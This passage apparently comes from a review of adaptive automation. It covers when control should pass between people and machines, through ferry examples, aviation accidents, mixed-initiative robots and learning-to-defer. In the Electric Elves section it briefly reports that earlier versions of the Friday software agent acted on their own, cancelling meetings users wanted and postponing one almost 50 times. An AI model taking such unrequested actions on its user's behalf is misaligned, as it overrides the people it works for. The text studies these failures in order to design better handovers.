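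Suppose a system on the ferry reads the captain's workload every ten seconds, and steering by hand adds 20 points to whatever the captain's other work requires. With a single threshold, the autopilot steers after any reading above 70 and the captain steers after any other reading. A rule with two thresholds looks like this:

**If the captain is steering and the reading is above 70, the autopilot takes over. If the autopilot is steering and the reading is below 50, the captain takes over. Otherwise nothing changes.**

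The table gives the person or machine steering at each reading, followed by the captain's total workload.

| Seconds | Workload from other tasks | One threshold (70) | Two thresholds (70 and 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | Captain, 65 | Captain, 65 |
| 10 | 52 | Captain, 72 | Captain, 72 |
| 20 | 54 | Autopilot, 54 | Autopilot, 54 |
| 30 | 53 | Captain, 73 | Autopilot, 53 |
| 40 | 55 | Autopilot, 55 | Autopilot, 55 |
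| 50 | 52 | Captain, 72 | Autopilot, 52 |
| 60 | 46 | Autopilot, 46 | Autopilot, 46 |
| 70 | 44 | Captain, 64 | Captain, 64 |

With one threshold, the steering changes hands six times in just over a minute, although the captain's other work hardly varies. With two thresholds, it changes hands only twice.

The gap between the upper and lower thresholds should be at least as large as the workload of the task that moves, which here is 20 points. Let b be the workload from other tasks, d the workload that steering adds, H the upper threshold and L the lower one. If b stays constant, control will go back and forth only when b + d is above H and b is below L, which is possible only if H − L is smaller than d. If the lower threshold were 60 instead of 50, the steering would change hands six times again.

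Scallen and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a minimum time before a task can change hands again. With a single threshold of 70 and a minimum of 30 seconds, the steering in the example would change hands only twice. But the captain would get it back just after the 40-second reading, when the other work is at its peak, and would have to keep steering at a reading of 72. A minimum time prevents rapid switching whatever its cause, but it can also block a change the person needs.

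### How much does switching cost?

Scallen and colleagues studied how frequent switching affects people by putting six pilots, who averaged 3,708 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots monitored gauges and managed fuel by hand throughout. A third task, keeping a moving cursor on a target, alternated between the pilot and the computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The switches followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment tested the effects of switching rather than any particular trigger for it.

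The pilots tracked the target most accurately with the shortest cycle, 15 seconds, and significantly better than with 60-second cycles, although the researchers had expected the shortest cycle to be the worst. The pilots also tended to report more mental effort and time pressure with the short cycles, but with only six pilots these differences fell just short of statistical significance. The conclusion in the paper's abstract that very short cycles disrupt performance fits the data poorly.

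Another possible explanation is that the short cycles helped because they ended each manual period before the pilots' tracking got worse. In the first 15 seconds after pilots took back the tracking task, their accuracy was about the same whichever cycle they were on. The differences arose later in the manual periods, as errors built up.

Handovers still appeared to disrupt the pilots' performance. Three of the five pilots who completed the debriefing said they couldn't track at their best immediately after taking over. In those first 15 seconds, the pilots also tended to manage the fuel less well when the tracking was difficult. An evaluation that measures only the task that changed hands could miss this kind of disruption to the person's other tasks.

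Each condition lasted five minutes, so these results don't show that pilots could tolerate 15-second switching for a whole flight. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* calls such cycling problematic as a long-term strategy because of the overhead of handovers. The cursor task also needs almost no background knowledge. A pilot can see at a glance where the cursor is, whereas a chemical plant operator needs time to get a feel for the process.

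### Giving work back to keep people alert

Most of these triggers relieve a person who has too much to do. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, instead tested a trigger for a supervisor who has stopped noticing the machine's mistakes. Over three 30-minute sessions, participants did much the same tasks as in the earlier experiments on complacency, with a computer handling the engine gauges.

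In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, because their monitoring was expected to have declined by then. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set criterion took over. Control groups left the gauges to the computer throughout. All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes, when the computer was controlling the gauges again, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before.

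The improvement lasted for the rest of the experiment, about 40 minutes, which is too short to show how often a supervisor would need such a spell over a working day. Still, the spell takes only ten minutes. The fixed schedule also worked without any measurement of the individual, so a plant could try it using only a clock.

This trigger is unusual because it may deliberately give a task to the worse performer, which a system that always chose the best performer for the next ten minutes would never do. The benefit comes later, when the person supervises better, much as the ferry captain's extra dockings in clear weather helped in fog.

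### When the change comes as a surprise

People can't supervise a system properly if they don't know what it has just started or stopped doing. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a 1994 Airbus A330 test flight at Toulouse. The pilots engaged the autopilot six seconds after take-off, with a target altitude of 2,000 feet. Two seconds later they reduced the left engine to idle to simulate a failure. At the same moment the autopilot switched to the mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and the pilots didn't notice.

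The autopilot had calculated the manoeuvre for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, which the aircraft had been achieving with both engines. With one engine it could climb at only 2,000. The autopilot kept raising the nose to reach the higher rate, and this mode had no limit on how far the nose could rise. The pilots realised that something was wrong but couldn't work out what the autopilot was doing or why. By the time the captain disconnected the autopilot, the nose had reached 31.6 degrees and it was too late to prevent the crash.

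In another of Inagaki's cases, the handover surprised the pilots. In 1985 the outer right engine of a Boeing 747 failed at 41,000 feet near San Francisco. The autopilot counteracted the resulting turn by lowering the left wing, while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the correction stopped. The aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet.

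At Toulouse the autopilot changed its own mode, and on the 747 the captain chose to take over, so neither aircraft had adaptive automation in the strict sense. But adaptive automation adds more changes of mode or control, based on a score the person may not be able to see. If a trigger had returned control of the 747 because the captain's workload was low, he would have received the same unbalanced aircraft with even less warning.

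One possible remedy is to tell people what the system is doing and why. Vogl and colleagues tested this by showing a panel with the current workload score and the thresholds in half of the aviators' sessions. The aviators could always see which tasks the computer was performing, and the panel showed them why. The researchers concluded that the panel increased workload, and recommended hiding it unless the pilot asks for it or a particular phase of flight calls for it.

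Their averages only partly support this. The aviators rated their workload at 60 to 62 out of 100 in all four conditions, with or without the panel. Their answers to questions that interrupted the simulation showed a somewhat better understanding of the current situation without the panel (about 0.78 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1), but much better predictions of what would happen next with it (about 0.63 against 0.29). A pilot who is about to receive a task from the computer needs to look ahead, so hiding the panel by default seems premature on this evidence.

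### A busy person and an unsuitable machine

A clearly announced change of control can still be a bad one. Suppose the ferry company installs a trigger that hands docking to the autopilot when the captain's workload passes a threshold. In clear weather the captain isn't busy, and so docks the ferry. In fog the captain has to watch the radar, listen for other ships and answer the radio, so the workload passes the threshold and the autopilot takes over. This is the reverse of how the work should be divided, and the ferry manages only 78 successful dockings in 100, fewer than the captain or the autopilot would achieve alone.

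Fog makes the captain busier and the autopilot worse at docking, so a trigger that responds only to the captain's workload switches to the autopilot when it is least suitable, even if all the sensors and thresholds work perfectly. Switching to the autopilot in fog would make sense only if overload lowered the captain's success rate below the autopilot's 50%.

Flight 447 had the same combination. When the airspeed readings failed, the pilots' workload must have risen sharply, and a system that reassigned tasks on workload alone would have tried to return control to an autopilot that had just lost the data it needed. The system in Vogl and colleagues' trial had a milder form of this weakness. The computer's target score was 85% on the tracking task and 80% on the other three, levels the researchers chose to be about as good as a novice or slightly better. But the system selected tasks by how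 much taking them over would reduce the aviator's workload, so it could take over a task the aviator was doing better.

A workload trigger can still be useful if it moves a different task. In fog, the ferry's computer could reduce the captain's workload without using the camera by filtering radio calls or keeping the log while the captain docks. The rule would then let the autopilot take over docking only if the captain is overloaded *and* visibility is good. Designers can include the visibility condition because they already know about fog. The rule doesn't help if an update makes the camera unreliable in low sun, unless somebody has recorded the failures and changed the rule.

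In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) start from the machine's failure instead of the person's workload. They study assistive robots that get stuck in untidy, changing surroundings such as homes and need a person's help to recover. They aim to match each robot with the most competent operator while keeping the operators' workload down. This makes suitability a direct basis for assigning work, but it requires an up-to-date estimate of how well each operator can handle each kind of failure. An operator who is rarely assigned a certain kind of failure provides little evidence for that estimate and gets little practice.

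## Who should decide when work changes hands?

A computer that detects when work should change hands could advise the operator and wait, instead of moving the work itself. Charles Billings, an aviation researcher at NASA, and David Woods argued for *human-centred automation*, in which a person keeps final authority over the machine. As Inagaki describes the principle, only the operator may decide how and when the division of work changes.

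There is also a practical case against letting a computer reassign work by itself. Computers fail because of broken hardware, software errors or bad data, so the operator has to keep checking that the computer reassigns work sensibly, in addition to doing the original job. People are poor at that kind of monitoring, so a system meant to reduce their workload may give them another task they do badly.

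Rouse argued in 1988 that people have the least capacity to manage a machine when they most need its help. Anyone with enough time and attention to instruct the machine and check on it could probably do the task with little or no help. The machine may have to start the handover itself, because a person overloaded enough to need help is too overloaded to ask for it.

Loss of cabin pressure is an extreme case, since thin air can impair pilots' judgement before they notice. The Royal Australian Air Force has drawn lessons from an emergency that an automatic landing system handled safely after pressurisation failed. If such a system could take over only when the pilot asked, it couldn't help a pilot who had passed out. In most emergencies, though, the person is just busy, and the effort of asking depends on the design. Pressing one button takes much less attention than programming a new route.

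The dispute is about whether designers may ever go beyond level 5 on the ten-level scale, the last level at which the computer needs the person's approval to act. The ground-collision system in some combat aircraft is at level 6, but it warns the pilot first and does nothing more if the pilot responds with a vigorous manoeuvre.

### Stopping or continuing a take-off

Inagaki thought that qualitative argument could not settle the question, so he mathematically analysed the decision a pilot faces when an engine fails while the aircraft is accelerating along the runway. The pilot must either stop or take off and then make an emergency landing. The standard rule is that the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and otherwise continue. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

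The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and, if so, pull back the throttles. Inagaki noted in his original paper on the problem that there were reports every year of inappropriate stops in which the aircraft overran the runway.

In Inagaki's model, the sensor can give a false alert. The pilot may also hesitate over whether to believe the alert, or may misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of engine failure. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. For the moment after an alert, Inagaki compared the expected loss if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer does. An expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

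A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a comparison works below V1. The computer stops the aircraft at every alert, and one alert in five is false. The pilot can recognise false alerts and makes the right choice nine times out of ten, but one time in ten hesitates and stops too late.

| Speed | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of a late stop | Computer's expected loss | Pilot's expected loss |
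|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| In between | 5 | 10 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Just below V1 | 10 | 100 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

Hesitation does little harm far below V1 because plenty of runway remains, so the pilot's ability to recognise a false alert matters more than a fast reaction. Just below V1, a moment's hesitation can leave too little runway to stop, and the computer's expected loss is a fifth of the pilot's.

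Inagaki proved more generally that who should have authority during take-off depends on the aircraft's speed. The pilot should have it when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

Unlike a workload trigger, this comparison accounts for how well both the pilot and the computer would decide. But it requires numbers that airlines may struggle to obtain. In the example, the computer should have authority just below V1 only if the pilot hesitates more than 2% of the time. It would be hard to measure a particular pilot's rate that precisely, because most pilots rarely face this decision outside a simulator.

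A better display might reduce a pilot's hesitation, but in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray in 1999, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as they were when authority passed between the person and the computer. The message "Engine failure" needs interpreting, because the pilot should stop if it appears before V1 and continue if it appears after. Inagaki had proposed displaying "Abort" or "Go" instead, though the pilot would still have to decide whether to believe the message. He had also proved that pilots would need direct support of this kind if they always had authority.

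The best arrangement also depends on what the designer wants to improve. In 2001, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. Level 6, where the computer acts unless the operator objects in time, gave the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator, was best for workload. Level 5, the only level they tested that leaves final authority with the operator, was not the best on either measure.

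### Calling a play

With *adaptable automation*, the operator decides when to change the division of work while the system is running. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reports the usual criticism, that deciding how much to automate adds to the operator's workload. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman tried to make those decisions easier by copying how people delegate to other people.

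A manager can give a competent employee a broad goal or detailed instructions, because both understand how the job breaks down into smaller tasks. Miller and Parasuraman argue that the operator and the machine need a similar shared model of the job, so that the operator can delegate all or any part of it. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes five kinds of instruction. The operator can state a goal, prescribe a plan, rule out certain actions or require certain actions, and the machine must comply or report that it can't. The operator can also set priorities for the machine to apply in situations nobody has planned for.

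His Playbook interface takes its name from team sports, in which a coach calls a named play and the players work out the details. One prototype helps an operator plan missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator might select "Airfield Denial", a play that already includes the flight in, the attack and the flight out. The operator must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. After that, the operator can press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planning software.

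An operator who wants more control can open the inbound flight and choose whether the aircraft travel in formation or spread out, or set waypoints for individual aircraft. The operator can specify the plan down to the smallest actions that the aircraft can perform on their own, but a workable plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. If the operator chooses a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports that the plan is impossible.

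Playbook partly meets Rouse's objection, since an operator in a hurry can call a play and leave the details to the software. But the operator still has to notice that a new play is needed. Miller also expects supervisors to know the machine's limits and to give more detailed instructions when they doubt its abilities, which is difficult if their trust no longer matches what the machine can do. He wanted the software to monitor progress during a mission and report when equipment failures or headwinds made the plan unlikely to succeed, so that the operator would still make the decision but have help noticing when one was needed.

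Parasuraman, Miller and three colleagues tested a simple version of Playbook in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005). People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They used automated plays, steered the robots by setting waypoints, or could use both methods. The researchers concluded that flexible delegation improved performance. The study compared ways for a person to command robots, so it supports giving operators a choice but is weak evidence about whether a computer would choose better than they do.

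In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness* (2007), Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, called those results a partial validation on a relatively simple task. They warned that delegation interfaces could increase workload or slow the switch between tasks. They still wanted the user to be in charge, because a machine that changes the division of work without the user's approval or knowledge may become too unpredictable for its help to be worthwhile.

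The paper's own design was for one operator searching for roadside bombs with two ground vehicles and a helicopter. It included a software assistant that would suggest the next action and alert the operator to critical problems, and the operator could turn the assistant off. The paper did not test this design, but the proposal shows that even supporters of operator control wanted a machine to prompt the operator.

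### Laboratory comparisons

Inagaki reviews experiments from the early 1990s in which people did several tasks at once. In one, Hancock, Arthur and Caird let some people choose when to automate a tracking task, while others always tracked by hand or always left it to the computer. Those who could choose were more efficient at a second task, which involved allocating resources. Because both alternatives were fixed, the result is clearer evidence for flexible division of work between person and computer than for giving the person authority over it.

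In a more direct comparison in 1993, Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer switched on the automation by itself instead of asking for the person's approval. A year later, Harris and colleagues compared changes that people started with changes that the computer started. Their results suggested that leaving the choice to people was less beneficial when workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly.

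In another experiment, Harris, Hancock and Arthur found that tired people were less likely to turn on automation, even when they were supposed to use it. This extends Rouse's argument beyond overload, because a tired operator may have plenty of time to ask for help and still not ask. A simpler interface would not necessarily fix that.

### When either party can switch

In *mixed-initiative control*, either the person or the machine can start a change in who does what. Hussein and Abbass suggest that the machine could decide in special circumstances, such as hard time limits, and the person could decide otherwise. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports a test of a less restricted version, in which either could switch at almost any time.

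Their operators drove a small wheeled robot with a joypad, or clicked on a map and let the robot find its own way there. Planning software calculated how fast the robot could ideally be moving towards its goal, ignoring any obstacles missing from the map. A program called the control switcher subtracted the robot's actual speed and smoothed the shortfall over time:

**New average = 0.06 × current shortfall + 0.94 × previous average**

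In the first version, control changed hands whenever this average exceeded 0.07 metres per second. This happened far too often in a pilot test, so Chiou and colleagues wrote a second version with less abrupt rules. It switches control only if the average shortfall is large and the robot isn't reversing, since a reversing driver is probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

The switcher transfers control only when the current driver, whether person or robot, falls far short, and it doesn't estimate whether the other would do better. On the ferry, such a program might treat a captain's sensible slowness in fog as poor performance and, like a workload trigger, hand docking to the autopilot at the wrong time.

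In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. In one area, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made its autonomous navigation worse. In another, they made the operator compare pairs of three-dimensional shapes on cards while the robot still needed driving. In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through part of a university building. They had to find hazard signs and stuffed animals that represented disaster victims, and mark both on a floor plan.

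| Who could switch control | Simulated robot: time | Simulated robot: workload | Real robot: time | Real robot: workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 327.9 s | 25.9 |
| Operator or computer | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 349.5 s | 29.9 |
| Computer only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | – | – |
| Nobody; joypad throughout | – | – | 366.3 s | 38.9 |

In the simulation, people finished significantly faster and reported less workload when the computer could switch control, either alone or along with the operator, than when only the operator could. But the operator-only times came from the same people's first visit, seven months earlier, so practice may explain much of the difference. Comparing the other two conditions is fairer because the researchers varied their order. People were significantly faster when both they and the computer could switch control than when only the computer could,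 which is evidence for keeping some human authority.

The computer also started only 1.3 of the average 13.6 switches in the mixed condition, and for four of the 16 people it started none. Its presence could still have helped. Most participants said they trusted it to take over if they neglected the robot, which may have freed them to concentrate on the cards.

With the real robot, the researchers varied the order of all the conditions. Operators who controlled the switching were significantly faster than those who had only the joypad. When the computer could switch too, the average time was between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. Twelve people are too few to rule out that letting the computer switch helped or hurt.

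Chiou and colleagues think *conflict for control* explains the weaker result. When some operators left the planned path to look more closely at a hazard sign, the switcher detected a lack of progress and gave control to the robot, and the operators took it back. Control changed hands 15.1 times per run, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch. Operators who had more computer-initiated switches also took longer, although this may be because slow driving triggers more switches.

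A conflict of this kind contributed to the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya. During the approach, the pilot accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot decided to land anyway but did not follow the correct procedure to cancel the command. When the pilot pushed the controls to descend, the autopilot countered with a stronger command to climb, and the pilot pushed harder.

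Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues tried to reduce such conflicts by giving the switcher more information about the operator (*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, 2022). A webcam tracked whether the operator was facing the screen, and a program inferred the operator's destination from the robot's path and direction. If the operator looked away while driving, the computer could take over. If an attentive operator seemed to be exploring something of interest, the switcher did not change who was in control.

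Thirteen people tried the old and new switchers in a simulated disaster site. With the new one, the conflicts they reported fell from an average of 9.0 to 3.9 per run, and collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23. Completion time and workload did not change significantly. The experiment had no condition in which only the operator could switch, so it doesn't show whether the new switcher was better than having no computer-initiated switches.

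### Which decisions suit a computer?

These studies disagree partly because some tasks leave less time to decide than others. A pilot near V1 who thinks for two seconds may lose the chance to stop, whereas an operator who was slow to switch during the search of the university building usually lost only a little time. Harris and colleagues' finding about abrupt changes in workload fits this pattern, since a gradual increase gives people time to act before they are overloaded.

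The other main difference is in what the computer can detect. In the simulated arena, the robot only had to get to the far end and back, so slow progress was a good indicator of trouble. In the building, slow progress could also mean that the operator was reading a sign, which the switcher could not detect. Letting a computer decide is safer when the goal is fixed and its sensors can measure progress towards it. If the operator may change the goal without the computer knowing, the computer should ask first.

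Both conditions can apply to a single job. The ferry's computer could stop the engines if the ferry were seconds from hitting the quay and the captain had not reacted, because nobody wants a collision and there is no time to ask. In fog, it could warn the captain several minutes earlier and let the captain decide which of them should dock the ferry. This division also limits the damage from a wrong guess, since an unnecessary stop would delay the ferry by a few minutes but a collision could sink it.

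### Who is answerable?

Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command is legally responsible for the outcome of a flight, however much of it is automated. This includes remote pilots. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett's objection that authority can then be separated from responsibility. A pilot can give authority to a machine and take it back, but remains responsible for a safe outcome throughout.

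Suppose a computer has authority just below V1 and damages the aircraft by stopping it because of a false alert. The pilot is then responsible for a decision the computer made. A right to override the computer would help in theory, but a pilot with one or two seconds would have little chance to use it.

A more capable machine can leave operators less prepared to overrule it, even though they remain responsible for it. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) compared two autopilots for reconnaissance flights. The one with automatic collision avoidance performed more predictably and consistently. But under high workload, only 44.4% of participants using it passed a test of whether they understood the situation, compared with 70.3% using the other autopilot, which relied on waypoints.

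Miller's version of delegation addresses the mismatch by leaving the supervisor with overall responsibility and enough authority to match it. This is reasonable for an operator who calls a play and has time to change it. It works less well for decisions that take a second or two, where the people who programmed the machine have already made the important choices. In the take-off example, they chose the speed at which authority passes to the computer and accepted a certain rate of false alerts.

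It would be fairer to hold the designers and the airline responsible for that rule, and the pilot responsible for the decisions it leaves open. Investigators could separate these responsibilities only if the aircraft recorded who had authority at each moment and what caused that authority to change.

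## Can an algorithm work out the best handover?

When designers fix the aircraft speed at which authority passes to a computer, they do one calculation in advance and apply it to every pilot. An algorithm could repeat the calculation for each decision, using current estimates of how well the person and the machine would do. Inagaki's take-off model compared expected losses in this way, but it considered only one handover. Outside the cockpit there is often time for several handovers, and the person may answer late or not at all.

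### Planning for a person who doesn't answer

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), a software agent plans a sequence of actions called a transfer-of-control strategy. H stands for giving the decision to a human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting. Under the strategy H(5)A, the agent asks the person and decides by itself if they haven't answered within five minutes.

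The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. In a simplified form, this is a sum over all the times t at which somebody might make the decision:

**Expected utility = Σ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)]**

P(t) is the probability that the decision is made at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by the person or machine in control then, and W(t) is the harm from having waited until then. Postponing reduces the harm from waiting but causes some harm itself.

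Suppose people are sitting in a meeting room, and an agent has to tell them whether its user is coming. The user's answer is worth 10 points and the agent's guess is worth 6. Waiting loses a total of 1 point after five minutes, 4 after ten, 13 after fifteen and 40 after twenty, when everyone leaves without a decision. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes loses 2 points, but nobody has to sit and wait. The table shows the expected utility for users with different chances of answering in any five-minute period, assuming answers arrive at the end of a period.

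| Strategy | 5% chance | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide | 5.2 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Postpone, ask, then decide after 15 minutes | 4.6 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Ask and wait until everyone leaves | −33.3 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Postponing is the best choice only in the middle column, because a user who almost never answers won't use the extra time and one who almost always answers doesn't need it. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. They also proved that the agent should eventually take the decision back if the expected loss from waiting longer grows larger than the benefit of having the person decide instead of the agent.

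### Seven months with Friday

Scerri and colleagues applied these strategies in Electric Elves, a system that ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used from June to December 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user for presentations and ordered lunch.

An earlier version of Friday had learned from examples when to ask its user and when to act alone. If it had learned to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then told it to act alone after five minutes without an answer, and one copy of Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

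The new version used a Markov decision process, a planning method that looks ahead to compute the best action in every possible state. A single meeting had 2,800 states, each a combination of details such as the time, the user's location and earlier postponements. One large postponement now scored better than many small ones, and a rule prevented a fourth postponement. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers' formula gave 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking first and then deciding, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely.

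Friday monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. The new version never repeated the old one's serious mistakes, although it sometimes consulted users a few minutes earlier than necessary. These results are encouraging for a system in daily use, but the users included all three of the paper's authors, and nobody ran the two versions side by side. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

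The software agents working with Friday turned out not to need elaborate planning to auction the weekly presentation slot. Conditions varied so little from week to week that three lines of code, which asked a person and then decided, closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the full planner. An elaborate handover algorithm is worth building only where the best strategy keeps changing.

The planner also assumed that any user who answered was right. This is reasonable when the question is whether the user is coming to a meeting, but a radiologist can answer a question about a scan promptly and still be wrong.

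### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* addresses that problem by training a model to make decisions and to choose which ones to pass to a human expert. Mou and colleagues credit Madras, Pitassi and Zemel with the original version in 2018. Earlier programs could decline to answer when unsure, but they didn't consider whether the person who received the case would do better.

Let r be 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if the model decides it. Let the model's error be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and likewise for the expert. Training tries to minimise the average of a combined loss:

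**Combined loss = (1 − r) × model's error + r × expert's error**

Only the party that decides the case can add to the loss. In the notation of the ferry example, with c now standing for a single case such as one X-ray, the expected loss is 1 − m(c) if the model decides and 1 − h(c) if the expert does. The best rule follows directly:

**Defer when h(c) ≥ m(c)**

The system should defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's.

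A training algorithm that improves a model in small steps can't be guided by the number of errors, because a small step usually leaves that number unchanged. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute. The model scores every possible answer and "defer". Training raises the score of the correct answer, and raises the score of "defer" whenever the expert got that example right. Mou and colleagues show that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores end up in proportion to the probability that each answer is correct and the probability that the expert is right. If the model gives pneumonia an 80% chance and the expert is right on 83% of such cases, the scores for "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and "defer" are in the ratio 80:20:83, and the system defers because "defer" scores highest.

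### When the expert's accuracy changes

Ordinary learning to defer treats h as fixed for each kind of case. With drift it becomes h(t, c), and the rule becomes:

**Defer when h(t, c) ≥ m(c)**

Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and an expert is right in 83% in the first half of a shift and 72% in the second. The same X-ray may then go to the expert in the first half of the shift but stay with the model in the second.

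| Rule | First half | Second half | Whole shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Expert decides everything | 83% | 72% | 77.5% |
| Defer according to the expert's average | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Defer according to the expert's accuracy at the time | 83% | 80% | 81.5% |

The expert's average accuracy of 77.5% is below the model's 80%, so a rule that uses the average never defers to the expert. A rule that takes the time into account has the expert read 500 of every 1,000 cases and gets 15 more right. As on the ferry, switching helps only because the better party changes. In practice, a model is also more confident about some cases than others, so a rule based on the expert's average would still defer some of the hard ones.

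### Following a person through a session

Mou and colleagues built two systems that use this time-dependent rule. One learns a separate "defer" score for each position in a session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from case to case and factors in whether the expert was right the last time the system deferred. They compared both with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time.

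In the first test, the systems sorted small photographs into ten categories. The experts were simulations that copied how the accuracy of three real crowd workers changed over a session.

| How the worker's accuracy changed | Ordinary system | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| A temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Early improvement, later a partial decline | 93.9% | 94.8% |

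The researchers then replayed the workers' actual answers, 200 from each. The network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over the ordinary system, although the last gain could be due to chance. These are the paper's only results with real answers from people who drifted. Mou and colleagues picked the three workers from the only 18, out of 2,571 in the data set, who lost more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. A system that followed an ordinary worker would probably gain much less.

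Mou and colleagues' second test used chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. The pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. When they scaled it to the range of accuracy measured in real radiologists, the drift was too small to change who should read the X-rays, so they exaggerated it. With the exaggerated drift, the recurrent network raised the average score over 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.836. The score is the probability that the system ranks an X-ray with the finding above one without it.

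They fairly call this a stress test, but the result without the exaggeration matters more to a hospital. That result suggests that ordinary tiredness may seldom make a radiologist worse than the model at reading cases that would otherwise go to the radiologist, which fits the mixed evidence on radiologists' fatigue. A third test, which used abusive tweets and entirely invented accuracy curves, gave gains of about one percentage point.

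The timetable did about as well as the recurrent network in most of these comparisons. When the researchers withheld all information about the expert's successes and failures in the photograph test, the network lost at most 0.36 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from knowing when this expert usually gets worse, and a hospital could put those times in a staff rota.

Feedback helped more when a simulated worker departed from the usual pattern. When the workers became 15 percentage points less accurate for five photographs, feedback recovered between 0.2 and 0.6 points of the system's accuracy during the lapse. The network was less dependable when a session ran ten photographs longer than any it was trained on. In a session of that length, it did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary system for one worker whose accuracy was also ten points lower than expected.

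### Learning while the work goes on

Both of these systems need a training record that includes the expert's answer to every case. Few workplaces have one, and experts join and leave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns as cases arrive. It can choose only among the experts available at the time, and its only feedback is whether its choice was right.

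A system that always took the apparently best option would learn nothing about the others, so this one sometimes chooses at random. Dang and colleagues measure the loss due to learning by the system's *regret*, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule chosen with hindsight. They prove that expected regret is at most a constant times T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. If the constant were 1, expected regret would be at most 100 after 1,000 cases and 10,000 after a million, so the limit on the average extra loss per case would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

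The proof requires a single simple linear rule to do as well, by the measure used in training, as choosing the best such rule separately for each case. This is hard to satisfy when the experts' suitability changes over time, but easier if the system's inputs include the time or other signs of the change.

In the main experiment, the system sorted 100,000 Reuters news stories into four topics with the help of three artificial experts. Each expert was perfect on two topics and guessed on the other two. The experts' availability fluctuated, and the topics they knew gradually changed. The system's accuracy rose during the run, and it mostly sent stories to experts who got them right. The right choice of expert was clearer than it would usually be with real experts, who rarely know two subjects perfectly and nothing about the rest.

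In another experiment, Dang and colleagues used human labels for photographs. They pooled many people's answers into three "experts" and added errors so that each was good at different categories. The system was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a simpler rule that consulted a random expert whenever the model was less than 50% confident. The comparison shows that knowing which expert is good at what improves accuracy, but it doesn't test drift, because the experts' abilities were kept fixed.

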